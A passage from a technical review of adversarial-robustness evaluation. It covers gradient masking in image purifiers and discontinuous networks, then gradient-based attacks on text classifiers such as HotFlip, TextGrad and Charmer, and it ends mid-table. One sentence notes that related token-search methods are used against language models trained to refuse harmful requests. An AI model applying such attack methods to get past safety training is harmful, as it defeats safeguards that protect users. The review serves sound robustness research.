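PixelDefend and Defense-GAN were early purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. Purifiers remain popular because they don't require retraining the classifier, but they are still difficult to test.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues tested image compressors as defences in *Keep It Real* (2025), on the theory that compression removes small perturbations along with other fine detail. The table gives the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet under ten-step attacks with ε = 4/255. For the last column, they trained a network to imitate each compressor and used that network's gradients on the backward pass.

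| Compressor | No attack | Compressor's own gradient | BPDA with the identity | BPDA with an imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| JPEG (smoothed to give it a gradient) | 70.3% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior, a compressor built from neural networks, is a clear case of gradient masking. It seemed immune to attacks through its own gradient, since even 400 steps at ε = 16/255 left accuracy at 77.8%. When Räber and colleagues replaced that gradient with random numbers, accuracy was 76.6%, so the true gradient had helped the attack no more than noise did. This control usefully adds to the five warning signs because it tests the gradient directly.

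CRDR, another neural compressor, has a realism setting that makes it replace discarded detail with plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves. By contrast, its own gradient gave a much stronger attack than either version of BPDA, as one would expect if the gradient is useful.

But ten steps were too few. With 400 steps, accuracy fell from 36.1% to 19.2% on a sample of 5,000 images, and at ε = 8/255 it fell from 24.4% to 6.5%. At the smaller budget, the last 200 steps lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the attack seems close to its limit. CRDR with low realism kept only 7.7% accuracy. It was less accurate to begin with, but it also kept only about half as large a share of its original accuracy.

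Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes compressors harder to attack and that masking doesn't explain the difference. In their measurements, the loss surface was about equally rough with high and low realism, so realism didn't add to the masking. However, both surfaces were about six times as rough as that of the classifier alone, so both accuracy figures could still be too high.

The group had recommended compression in an earlier paper, so they had some reason to favour it. They still found that the apparent robustness of repeated compression, which that paper had studied, came largely from masking. When they put CRDR in front of leading adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, every classifier became less accurate under attack.

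### Energy-based and diffusion purifiers

Other purifiers change the image in many small random steps. An energy-based purifier moves it towards images that a network rates as more likely, adding a little noise at each step. A diffusion purifier adds noise to the image and then gradually removes it.

Attackers struggled with these defences because backpropagation through so many steps needs too much memory. One energy-based purifier runs for 1,500 steps, but standard backpropagation ran out of graphics memory after 150 in tests reported in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026). Many earlier tests had therefore used BPDA or other approximations.

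Du and colleagues save only the image at each step and move it out of graphics memory. On the backward pass they load one image at a time, repeat that single step, and apply the chain rule to it. This gives the exact gradient in about twice the time, and the graphics memory required doesn't grow with the number of steps. They averaged 20 random draws for each gradient and judged each attacked image by 50 purifications, because a single one can go either way. The results are for 510 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255:

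| Purifier | No attack | BPDA with the identity | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |
| Diffusion, discrete steps | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Diffusion, continuous (DiffPure) | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |

BPDA, which had exposed inflated claims of robustness in 2018, led to inflated claims here. The DiffPure paper used another approximation and reported 70.6% robust accuracy, also far above what remains under an attack with the exact gradient. The energy-based result is for a modified purifier, which Du and colleagues retrained with a smooth activation to make exact gradients possible. The original version, with a reported robust accuracy of 54.9%, hasn't been tested against the same attack.

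Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, explain why BPDA fails against diffusion purifiers. Simple filters and JPEG return nearly the same image they receive, so a slope of 1 is a fair approximation. Diffusion purifiers make substantial, structured changes even to clean images, so that approximation is poor for them.

They also found an attack that needs less computation than the exact gradient. They computed perturbations through a surrogate, a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, which is easy to differentiate. They then tested the perturbed images on eight other purifiers, which they had not queried or differentiated when making the images. All the systems shared one ordinary classifier, whose weights the attacker knew.

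At ε = 4/255, the perturbations succeeded on an average of 79.5% of the images that every system had classified correctly, with rates from 58.0% to 96.2% across the eight purifiers. The success rate against DiffPure was 63.6%, compared with 15.8% when Wang and colleagues used the identity on the backward pass and 6.0% when they attacked the classifier alone. Against SSNI, a diffusion purifier from 2025, it was 91.2%. These attackers had much less information than a white-box attacker, so the low success of earlier attacks mostly reflected a poor choice of gradient.

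Diffusion purifiers still provide some robustness. DiffPure kept 41.8% accuracy under attack with the exact gradient, well above the 0.0% that RobustBench lists for an undefended network at the same perturbation budget. That is roughly what early adversarial training achieved, but well below the best current networks.

### A randomised defence that passes its tests

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, report one of the best results so far for a randomised defence. They freeze the weights of an adversarially trained network, insert small trainable functions before its activations, and train these functions on noisy images. In use, the system adds fresh noise to every image, then smooths the image with 50 passes of an edge-preserving filter.

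On CIFAR-10, this system is 82.3% accurate on unaltered images and 76.1% accurate under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models at ε = 8/255. The original network is 47.0% accurate under attack. The system's score under attack is higher than any in the RobustBench comparison above, although its network has only about six million parameters. But the scores aren't directly comparable, because the attack on the randomised model used only AutoAttack's two APGD methods.

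Ye and colleagues tested for gradient masking by giving the attacker full knowledge of the system, using exact gradients and averaging over the noise. They also ran two other attacks. Accuracy was 75.8% under BPDA and 75.7% under the query-based Square Attack. No black-box attack clearly beat a white-box one in these results.

The reliability of the figures depends on the averaging over noise draws. Before filtering, the gradients for two noise draws on the same image are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.001, compared with 0.43 in a network with the same noise but without the trained functions. This difference could reflect real robustness, because one perturbation has to work for all draws. If their gradients cancel out, no small perturbation can raise the average loss much, at least under a linear approximation.

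It could also mean that a useful shared direction exists but takes many draws to find. If all the gradients are equally long, a cosine of 0.001 means the shared part makes up about a thousandth of each gradient's squared length. Averaging over 30 draws divides the squared length of the random part by 30, which still leaves it more than 30 times as large as the shared part. It would take about 1,000 draws to make the two equal. An attack with many steps also averages somewhat across them, but 30 draws, the most that Ye and colleagues report for a gradient attack, may not be enough.

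Ye and colleagues' results for the unfiltered system suggest this. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 74.9% with 5 draws to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30, and was still falling. With the filter, accuracy fell only from 80.5% with 5 draws to 79.7% with 30. This is encouraging, but they measured the cosines only without the filter, so it isn't clear how many draws the full system requires. The Square Attack results are also inconclusive, because the attack averaged only 20 draws for each score and the scores it compared were still noisy.

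The protection depends on the noise. When Ye and colleagues switched off both noise and filter, the adapted network kept only 37.4%, less than the network they started from. The functions were trained on noisy images, so this is a harsh test, but it shows that training alone didn't make the underlying network more robust.

Ye and colleagues ran all of these tests on their own defence, whereas outside groups ran the tests that broke PixelDefend and DiffPure. An outside attack that averages hundreds of draws per step would be a much better test of DIGN. It would also take a lot of computation, but Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust just because it slows attacks down.

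## Networks with discontinuous activations or layers

Most of the defences above put a non-differentiable step in front of an ordinary network, so the attacker only has to replace that one step on the backward pass. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, put a discontinuity in every layer instead. They expected this to defeat BPDA, which replaces non-differentiable steps with smooth approximations, because the approximation errors would build up from layer to layer.

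Other researchers broke the defence within a year. Soon afterwards, a different group found that the opposite change, using activations smoother than ReLU, made adversarially trained networks more robust.

### Keeping only the largest values

The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) activation keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, whereas ReLU treats each unit separately. In practice, k is a fixed share of the layer, such as 10%.

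In an example layer with five units and k = 2, an attacker can change the input by an amount t, which gives the units the values 0.9 + 3t, 0.501 − t, 0.499 + t, 0.2 and −0.3. The next layer multiplies the two values the layer keeps by the weights below and adds the results. The network outputs "yes" if the sum is positive.

| Unit | Weight | Value at t = 0 | Value at t = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
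| 1 | 1 | 0.900 (kept) | 0.906 (kept) |
| 2 | 2 | 0.501 (kept) | 0.499 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.499 | 0.501 (kept) |
| 4 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.300 | −0.300 |
| Output | | 1.902 ("yes") | −0.096 ("no") |

The tiny change in t replaces unit 2 with unit 3 among the winners, which flips the answer. With ReLU, the output would have moved only from 1.104 to 1.102.

The gradient does not reflect this jump, because the output rises by 1 for each unit of t on both sides of the swap. An attacker who wants a lower output therefore reduces t and moves away from the swap. Unlike a decision tree, a k-WTA network has nonzero slopes almost everywhere, but they hold only over distances too short to be useful.

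Xiao and colleagues proved that the wider the layer, the smaller the input change that alters the set of winners, so the jumps lie closer together. Keeping a smaller share of the units also makes each jump larger. Training still works because in a wide enough layer, different training images have almost entirely different winners, so adjusting the weights for one image has little effect on the others.

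### The claim and the attack

The main experiments used an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of about 8/255 and k set to 10% of each layer. The third column gives the lowest accuracy that Xiao and colleagues measured under any of their attacks. The last column comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

| Activation and training | No attack | Original attacks | Adaptive attack |
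|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, normal | 92.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| k-WTA, normal | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial | 83.5% | 43.6% | not tested |
| k-WTA, adversarial | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The original black-box test used only transfer attacks. Adversarial examples made on another network left the adversarially trained k-WTA network with 73.4% accuracy. White-box attacks did more damage, so Xiao and colleagues didn't see the reverse pattern, which would have indicated gradient masking. But transfer is a weak test because, according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

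Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest score as the input moved in a random direction. The gap stayed roughly constant between jumps to new levels, all within a change of 0.1% to the input.

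The attack therefore had to find a useful direction from a wider region. At each of 100 steps, it combined measurements at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, with noise of about the same size as the perturbation budget. This took two million evaluations per image, compared with ten for a ten-step PGD attack. The attack succeeded almost completely against both networks.

The paper is unclear about what the attack measured at each copy. Its formula averages the network's own gradients, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes the attack as gradient averaging, but the text around the formula describes a black-box attack that estimates the slope from differences between outputs. These methods aren't equivalent when a function jumps. In the five-unit example, the average of the gradients between t = −0.03 and t = 0.03 is still 1, which points the wrong way. The outputs at those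 two points are 1.872 and −0.068, so the estimated slope is about −32, which points towards the swap. If the attack did average gradients, the slopes between the jumps of a real k-WTA network must contain more useful information than they do in this example.

The defence also made adversarial training ineffective. An adversarially trained ReLU network kept 43.6% accuracy under the original attacks, and Madry and colleagues' similar network does about as well under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained k-WTA network kept almost no accuracy. Its training used an ordinary gradient attack that couldn't find the strongest adversarial examples, so the network learned little about resisting them.

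### Activations smoother than ReLU

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, suspected that even the kink in ReLU makes the training attack too weak. They adversarially trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet with a one-step attack at ε = 4/255, and tested it with 200-step PGD at the same ε.

Their first experiment kept ReLU in the network and changed only the slope used on the backward pass. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0. The substitute, 1/(1 + e^(−10t)), rises gradually from 0 to 1, with a value of 0.38 at t = −0.05 and 0.62 at t = 0.05.

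| Smooth slope used for | No attack | 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Making the training attacks | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Using the matching smooth activation, Parametric Softplus, on the forward pass as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. SiLU, a smooth function that multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid, did best, with 42.3% robust accuracy and 69.7% accuracy on unaltered images. A 152-layer ReLU network reached only 39.4% robust accuracy, so changing the activation helped more than tripling the depth did.

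A smooth slope helps the attacker. It made the one-step attack stronger, cutting the accuracy of a normally trained network from 16.9% to 12.9%. But during adversarial training, the defender runs the attack, so a better gradient produces harder training examples, which the network learns to classify correctly. Anyone who attacks the finished network also gets good gradients, but has fewer adversarial examples to find. Smoothness also improves the defender's weight updates, which accounts for more of the gain in the table than the stronger attacks do.

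The defender can partly make up for ReLU's rough gradient with more computation. Training with two attack steps instead of one raised robust accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, but training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8 points.

Two controls suggest that smoothness itself matters. Most smooth activations also differ from ReLU by returning nonzero values for negative inputs, but a smooth version that returns zero there still reached 40.3% robust accuracy. Xie and colleagues also tested ELU, which is smooth only when its parameter α is 1. Its robust accuracy fell from 41.1% at α = 1 to 33.2% at α = 2, where the slope jumps from 2 to 1 at zero. CELU, a variant that is smooth for every α, lost only 0.5 points over the same range.

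The gains don't appear to come from gradient masking. Accuracy for the SiLU network fell from 48.7% under 5 PGD steps to 42.7% under 50 and 42.3% under 200, so the attack had nearly converged, and a budget of 16/255 broke the network completely. These ImageNet tests all used PGD. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues used AutoAttack, which includes a query-only attack, and three smooth activations still beat ReLU by 0.7 to 2.3 points.

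However, ELU and SiLU did worse than ReLU on CIFAR-10. Their training errors were also higher, by 10.6 and 4.1 points respectively, so the networks had trained badly. Smoothness alone is therefore not enough, and the best activation on one dataset can be a poor choice on another.

*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) reports that CELU beat ReLU on both ordinary and robust accuracy when the training attack used many PGD steps. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not isolated the effect of curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Parametric Softplus has a maximum curvature of 2.5, compared with 0.5 for SiLU, so low curvature could help explain SiLU's lead on ImageNet, though it doesn't explain SiLU's failure on CIFAR-10.

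### Spiking networks

Units in a spiking network communicate through pulses, loosely like nerve cells. Each unit adds up its input over several time steps into a membrane potential, and sends a 1 when the potential passes a threshold and a 0 otherwise. The output is therefore a step function of the potential, and its true slope is zero almost everywhere.

The usual way to train such a network directly is with a surrogate slope, and the attacker can use the same one. A common choice is a triangle centred on the threshold, where u is the potential minus the threshold and γ sets the triangle's width:

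```
surrogate slope = max(γ − |u|, 0) / γ²
```

*MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty during training that pushes potentials out of the range where this slope is nonzero. If γ = 1 and the potentials are normally distributed around the threshold, about 68% of them fall within the range when the standard deviation is 1, and about 38% when it is 2.

This could make the network more robust, because a small input change is less likely to push a distant potential across the threshold. But it also removes the slope the attacker needs, so gradient masking is a concern. The table gives accuracy for an 11-layer spiking network on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The attacker backpropagated either through every time step or through the units' average firing rates.

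| Training | Attacker's gradient | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Time steps | 0.88% | 20.55% |
| Normal | Firing rates | 3.37% | 27.18% |
| Adversarial | Time steps | 22.95% | 33.38% |
| Adversarial | Firing rates | 23.07% | 36.43% |

Jiang and colleagues argue that the improvement doesn't come from gradient masking. Examples transferred from a spiking network without the penalty did less damage than white-box attacks, and none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues appeared. The first point is weak evidence, because k-WTA also withstood transfer attacks better than white-box ones. Jiang and colleagues' "non-gradient" test used only random noise, which seldom fools even an undefended network. Seven attack steps are also few for a model with approximate gradients. A query attack would be a better check. So would a white-box attack with a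 wider triangle, because it would restore a slope to the units that the penalty has pushed out of range.

Even taken at face value, the table's best worst-case result, 33.38%, is lower than what early adversarial training achieved in ordinary networks against a stronger attack.

Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, tested more directly whether spikes protect a model by attacking four spiking object detectors, which find and label objects in photographs. Ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255 cut the mean average precision (a standard accuracy score between 0 and 1) of one detector, EMS-YOLO, from 0.528 to 0.042, a loss of 92.0%. A comparable non-spiking detector lost 95.9%. Under attack, the non-spiking detector reported almost no objects, whereas EMS-YOLO still reported 71% as many as before, nearly all of them wrong.

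APGD, the stronger attack, left EMS-YOLO with a slightly higher score after 100 steps (0.056) than ten-step PGD did. Both attacks minimised the detector's total confidence, not its accuracy, and APGD did better at that, removing 89.0% of the detections compared with PGD's 29.0%. The score was lower under PGD because that attack happened to leave more wrong detections behind, so the higher score under APGD need not be a sign of masking.

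Kang and Baek give three other reasons to think that the gradients were informative. Transferred examples had little effect, an attack aimed at the membrane potentials worked only on EMS-YOLO, and more PGD steps removed more detections. None of this evidence comes from a query attack, but if an attack removes 92% of a model's accuracy, gradient masking can't be making the model look much more robust than it is.

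### Quantised networks

Quantisation stores a network's weights and activations with fewer bits to save memory and computation. A 2-bit activation can take only four values, and a binarised one only two. Rounding to these values is a step function with zero slope almost everywhere.

The defence EMPIR combines three networks by majority vote: one with full precision, one with 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one with 2-bit weights and activations. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.5% under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.1. The developers' code already included a substitute slope for the rounding, so Tramèr and colleagues only had to average the three networks' probabilities and run 100 steps of PGD on the result. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, less than a third of the ε used in the original evaluation.

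The loss they used was not even well suited to a majority vote, in which two networks can outvote the third. They ran no gradient-free attack and didn't need one, because so little accuracy was left. The result doesn't directly cover binarised networks, but those also need a substitute slope if they are trained by gradient descent, and an attacker can use it in the same way.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, argue more broadly that robustness from quantisation is an illusion. They list three ways around the missing gradient: averaging, black-box search, and transfer from a full-precision version of the same network. Averaging won't work by itself, because the average of many zero slopes is still zero, so the attacker first has to substitute a usable slope or compare outputs. Transfer is more promising, since the full-precision version has nearly the same decision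 boundaries. They also state, without citing a source, that transfer attacks often succeed more against quantised targets than against full-precision ones.

### Hard selection and random-forest heads

A network can also be differentiable up to its last few steps and then make a discrete choice. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of several adversarially trained networks with one that assigns an image to the class whose prototype is closest to the image's features. Each prototype mixes a stable average from the training set with an average over the current batch of images. To compute the batch average, the original last layer first assigns every image to its highest-scoring class, which makes the output discontinuous.

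On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the change raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 93.7% to 91.9%. Robust accuracy rose by 1.6 to 5.6 percentage points across four networks.

Wang acknowledges that the hard assignment obscures the gradient, and so attacked the defence through two surrogates. One was the original network with its old last layer, and the other replaced each hard assignment with probabilities. Wang also ran Square Attack, which needs no gradient, on the real system. An earlier version of the defence, which used only the batch averages, had seemed robust until the original network proved to be a perfect surrogate for it. Most of the gain in robustness appears to come from the stable averages. Without them, the gain on one ImageNet model shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1.

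This is a more careful test than most, but the 2.3-point gain on CIFAR-10 is still uncertain:

- The reported figure is the lowest accuracy across all the attacks. There is no separate figure for Square Attack, so a reader can't tell whether the gradient-free attack agreed with the others.
- Both surrogates change the forward pass as well as the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that this can make an attack many times weaker.
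- The attacks ran for 40 steps instead of the usual 100, on a quarter of the test images. On 2,500 images, 2.3 points is fewer than 60 images.

A random forest can also be the last stage, with the network's features as its input. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest* claims that such a hybrid defends completely against white-box attacks. The forest has no useful gradient, but the layers that produce its input do, so the attacker may not need to differentiate the forest.

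Tramèr and colleagues used a suitable method against several other defences. The attacker picks an ordinary image from a different class, then alters the original image until its features at some inner layer match those of the chosen one. If the two sets of features are close enough to fall on the same side of the forest's thresholds, the forest must give both images the same label. The method may fail when the features come from an adversarially trained network, because small changes to the input then affect them much less. The robustness would then come from the network, and the forest's missing gradient would add little.

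## Text classifiers, where the input is discrete

The obstacle to a gradient attack on a neural text classifier is the input rather than the model. The model has usable gradients from its first layer to its last, but an attacker cannot turn one word into another with a slight change, the way they can slightly brighten a pixel.

### Tokens, one-hot vectors and embeddings

A text classifier first splits a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Depending on the model, a token is a character, a word or part of a word. A one-hot vector represents each token as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, 1 for that token and 0 for all others. Multiplying this vector by a table of learned numbers picks out the token's embedding, a shorter list of numbers that the rest of the network uses.

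The loss has a gradient with respect to the embedding, and an attacker can follow it as with an image, but the resulting point is almost never the embedding of a real token. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports embedding changes that substantially altered a model's representation of a text while leaving the nearest real token at each position the same. An attacker who has to submit text cannot use such changes.

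The perturbation budget is discrete too, and usually limits how many characters or words may change. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, so attackers rely on approximate searches.

### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose between real tokens. Swapping token a for token b changes the one-hot vector in two places: entry a falls from 1 to 0, and entry b rises from 0 to 1. The first-order expansion then gives:

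```
estimated gain in loss = (slope along entry b) − (slope along entry a)
                       = g · (E_b − E_a)
```

Here g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position, and E_a and E_b are the embeddings of the two tokens. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every possible swap at every position. Insertions and deletions each count as a series of swaps, because an insertion shifts the later characters of the word to the right and a deletion shifts them to the left.

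HotFlip uses beam search to combine several swaps. In each round, it keeps the most promising partly altered texts (ten in the main experiment), recomputes the gradient for each, and extends them by one more swap. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, five rounds take about 50 forward and backward passes, compared with about 700,000 forward passes to compute the true loss for every swap.

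Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. They allowed the attack to change at most 10% of the characters, and each change had to produce a word outside the vocabulary. The attack made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the articles with at least 90% confidence. When the wrong label needed only 50% confidence, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence.

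The alterations hardly affected crowd workers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% on the original articles to 85.71% on the altered ones. The network was more sensitive because it builds a representation for any string of letters, and the representation of a misspelling can be close to those of unrelated words. For example, its representation of "loral", a misspelling of "local", was close to those of "moral" and "coral".

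Whole words were much harder to swap. On film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two swaps, they found adversarial examples for only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. Few such examples may exist, or the gradient-based search may have missed them. Because so few swaps were permitted, trying them all would have shown which explanation was right.

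Researchers have since used related methods against language models trained to refuse harmful requests.

### A jump too long for the estimate

Suppose a vocabulary has three words, and each embedding is a single number e: 0.5 for "fine", 1 for "good" and 2.5 for "flawless". A classifier labels a review positive if this score is at least 0.8:

```
score = max(0, e) − 2 · max(0, e − 1)
```

The score rises until the word's embedding e reaches 1 and then falls. This could happen if extravagant praise in the training reviews was mostly sarcastic. The attacker has a negative review containing "fine" and wants the classifier to call it positive. The slope at "fine" is 1, so the estimated gain from replacing "fine" with another word is the new word's embedding minus the embedding of "fine".

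| Replacement for "fine" | Estimated gain | True gain | New score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Positive |
| "flawless" | 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | Negative |

The estimate ranks "flawless" first, although that word moves the score the wrong way. The slope is correct at the starting point, but the jump passes the crease at e = 1, where the slope changes sign. With a continuous input, the attacker could move from 0.5 to 0.8 and stop, or take short steps and recompute the slope, as PGD does. No word has an embedding of 0.8, so the attacker has to run the classifier on both candidates.

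### Measuring the error

Recent measurements suggest that such mistakes are common. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested swaps in GPT-2, an older language model that predicts the next token instead of assigning a label. In each of 300 passages, they chose 30% of the positions at random. At each position, they used the gradient to shortlist replacements, computed the true loss for each one, and kept the best if it raised the loss.

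| Replacement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Random token | 8.52 |
| Gradient's first choice | 8.91 |
| Best of the gradient's top 50 | 11.03 |
| Best of the gradient's top 100 | 11.65 |

The gradient's top-ranked token did little better than a random one, though the comparison isn't exact because the attack skipped any replacement that didn't raise the loss. Most of the gain came from checking more candidates. The longer shortlists beat random replacement by a wide margin, but Chan and colleagues didn't test the best of 50 random tokens, so it isn't clear how much of that margin came from the gradient.

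Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined how well the gradient ranks candidate token swaps. They searched for texts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and drew candidates from the gradient's top 1,024 tokens. Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. When the candidates came from the model's own predictions, many helpful tokens had poor gradient ranks, and the lowest-ranked were mostly punctuation and formatting. Some of the features studied respond only to one narrow pattern, so a classifier's loss may be easier to predict from the gradient.

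Linear estimates can be much more accurate for continuous changes. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) describes an experiment that gradually scaled down one token's internal state in a small language model. The typical effect on the answer's log-probability stayed within about 10% of the linear estimate. The experiment covered only eight maths solutions, but the result fits the idea that the length of the jump causes much of the error.

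This error matters when researchers use HotFlip to test a defence. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) reports that constraining some of a model's layers cut the damage from HotFlip from 16.2% to 5.2%. The attack used the gradient's first choice at each of five positions. The constraint may have made the model more robust or the linear estimate less accurate. A search that checks a shortlist of candidates at each position would help distinguish these explanations.

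### Optimising a mixture of words

Another approach is to make the choice of token continuous. The attacker gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of filling a position, feeds the network the average of their embeddings weighted by those probabilities, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent.

A mixture of words can fool the classifier even when none of the words would do so alone. In the three-word example, a mixture of 75% "fine" and 25% "flawless" has an average embedding of 1, which gives a score of 1 and a positive label. But the attacker has to submit one word or the other, and both give a negative label.

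Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, reduced this problem with the Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable way of drawing random samples. At a low temperature setting, each sample puts nearly all its weight on one token. The attacker minimises the average loss over many samples, so a mixture scores well only if the individual words do. In the example, words drawn from the 75/25 mixture score 0.25 on average, lower than "fine" alone.

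Their objective also rewards fluent text and similarity in meaning to the original. After optimising it, they sampled up to 100 discrete texts and stopped at the first that fooled the classifier. On news articles, this cut the accuracy of a classifier based on BERT, a widely used language model, from 95.1% to 2.5%. The attack took about 20 seconds per text, similar to a leading gradient-free attack. It can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, and it needs a separate number for every vocabulary item at every position.

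The optimised probabilities also transferred between models. Guo and colleagues optimised them on GPT-2, then submitted samples from them to the BERT classifier, using only the labels it returned. The classifier's accuracy fell to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries.

### With and without a gradient

A gradient-free attack can also replace words one by one. TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), measures how much each word affects the prediction, then tries replacing the most influential words with similar ones. BERT-Attack uses a language model to generate the replacements.

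Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, compared these attacks with their own, which relaxes both the choice of positions and the choice of tokens. Each attack could change up to a quarter of a text. SST-2 is a set of film reviews, AG News is the news collection that HotFlip used, and RoBERTa is a relative of BERT. The table gives success rates:

| Attack | Gradient | BERT, SST-2 | RoBERTa, SST-2 | BERT, AG News |
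|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Yes | 56.1% | 23.3% | 49.3% |
| TextFooler | No | 82.8% | 69.4% | 59.4% |
| BERT-Attack | No | 86.4% | 79.3% | 62.4% |
| BBA | No | 86.0% | 81.5% | 74.7% |
| Greedy search, TextGrad's candidates | No | 87.8% | 91.1% | 60.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | 85.7% | not tested | 70.3% |
| TextGrad | Yes | 93.5% | 96.5% | 74.5% |

HotFlip uses the gradient but came last in every column, so searching well mattered more than having the gradient. The fairest test of the gradient is to compare TextGrad with the greedy search, because both chose from the same kind of candidates. TextGrad beat the greedy search by about 5 to 14 percentage points. But BBA, which only queries the model, matched TextGrad on AG News.

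Charmer, a gradient-free character-level attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, did better still. It puts a space at each position to see which positions matter most, tries every character at those positions, and keeps the most damaging change. Against BERT on AG News, Charmer succeeded 98.5% of the time with an average of 3.7 character edits, while TextGrad succeeded 85.9% of the time and changed the equivalent of 55 characters. Both took eight to nine seconds per text. Gradients may still be useful, since Charmer could make misspellings that TextGrad couldn't, but the results show that an attacker can do very well without them in about the same time.

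These rates depend heavily on the set-up. The attack by Guo and colleagues succeeded on about 97% of the AG News articles in their own test, 70% in a test by Hou and colleagues, and 42% in one by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. Different limits on how far a text could change probably explain much of the gap. Attacks can also change a text's meaning, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a finding that 56.5% of the texts altered by TextGrad no longer meant the same thing.

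In security, an altered text also has to keep working. *WADBERT* (2026) describes a classifier that detects attacks in web requests. A method that used gradients to decide which words to change fooled the classifier more often than four gradient-free methods did. But the tests didn't establish that the altered requests were still valid or harmful.

### Training in embedding space

A defender doesn't need to submit text, so it can train on perturbed embeddings that match no word. Adversarial training then works as it does for images, with PGD changing the embeddings instead of the pixels, which avoids a slow search over words. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), a popular method called FreeLB takes several PGD steps for each batch, and FreeLB++ takes more steps within a larger region.

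Ebrahimi and colleagues tested how well training on perturbed embeddings protects a classifier against real character swaps. HotFlip fooled their normally trained classifier 98.2% of the time. Training on perturbed embeddings reduced this to 87.4%, and training on HotFlip's own swaps reduced it to 69.3%. To save time, they made all the training swaps for each text at once after a single backward pass, so the classifier never trained against the full beam search.

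*Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) reports more favourable results. Of the defences it tested against word substitution, FreeLB++ did best, with accuracy under TextFooler 13.6% higher than the previous best. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), a classifier trained with FreeLB kept 49.9% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, whereas Guo and colleagues list 12.6% for an ordinary BERT classifier. On long film reviews, the figures were 28.9% with FreeLB and 13.6% for ordinary BERT. The set-ups may differ, but FreeLB does seem to protect the classifier, at least on news.

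Hou and colleagues found much less on SST-2, where they compared several kinds of training directly:

| BERT trained on | No attack | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% |
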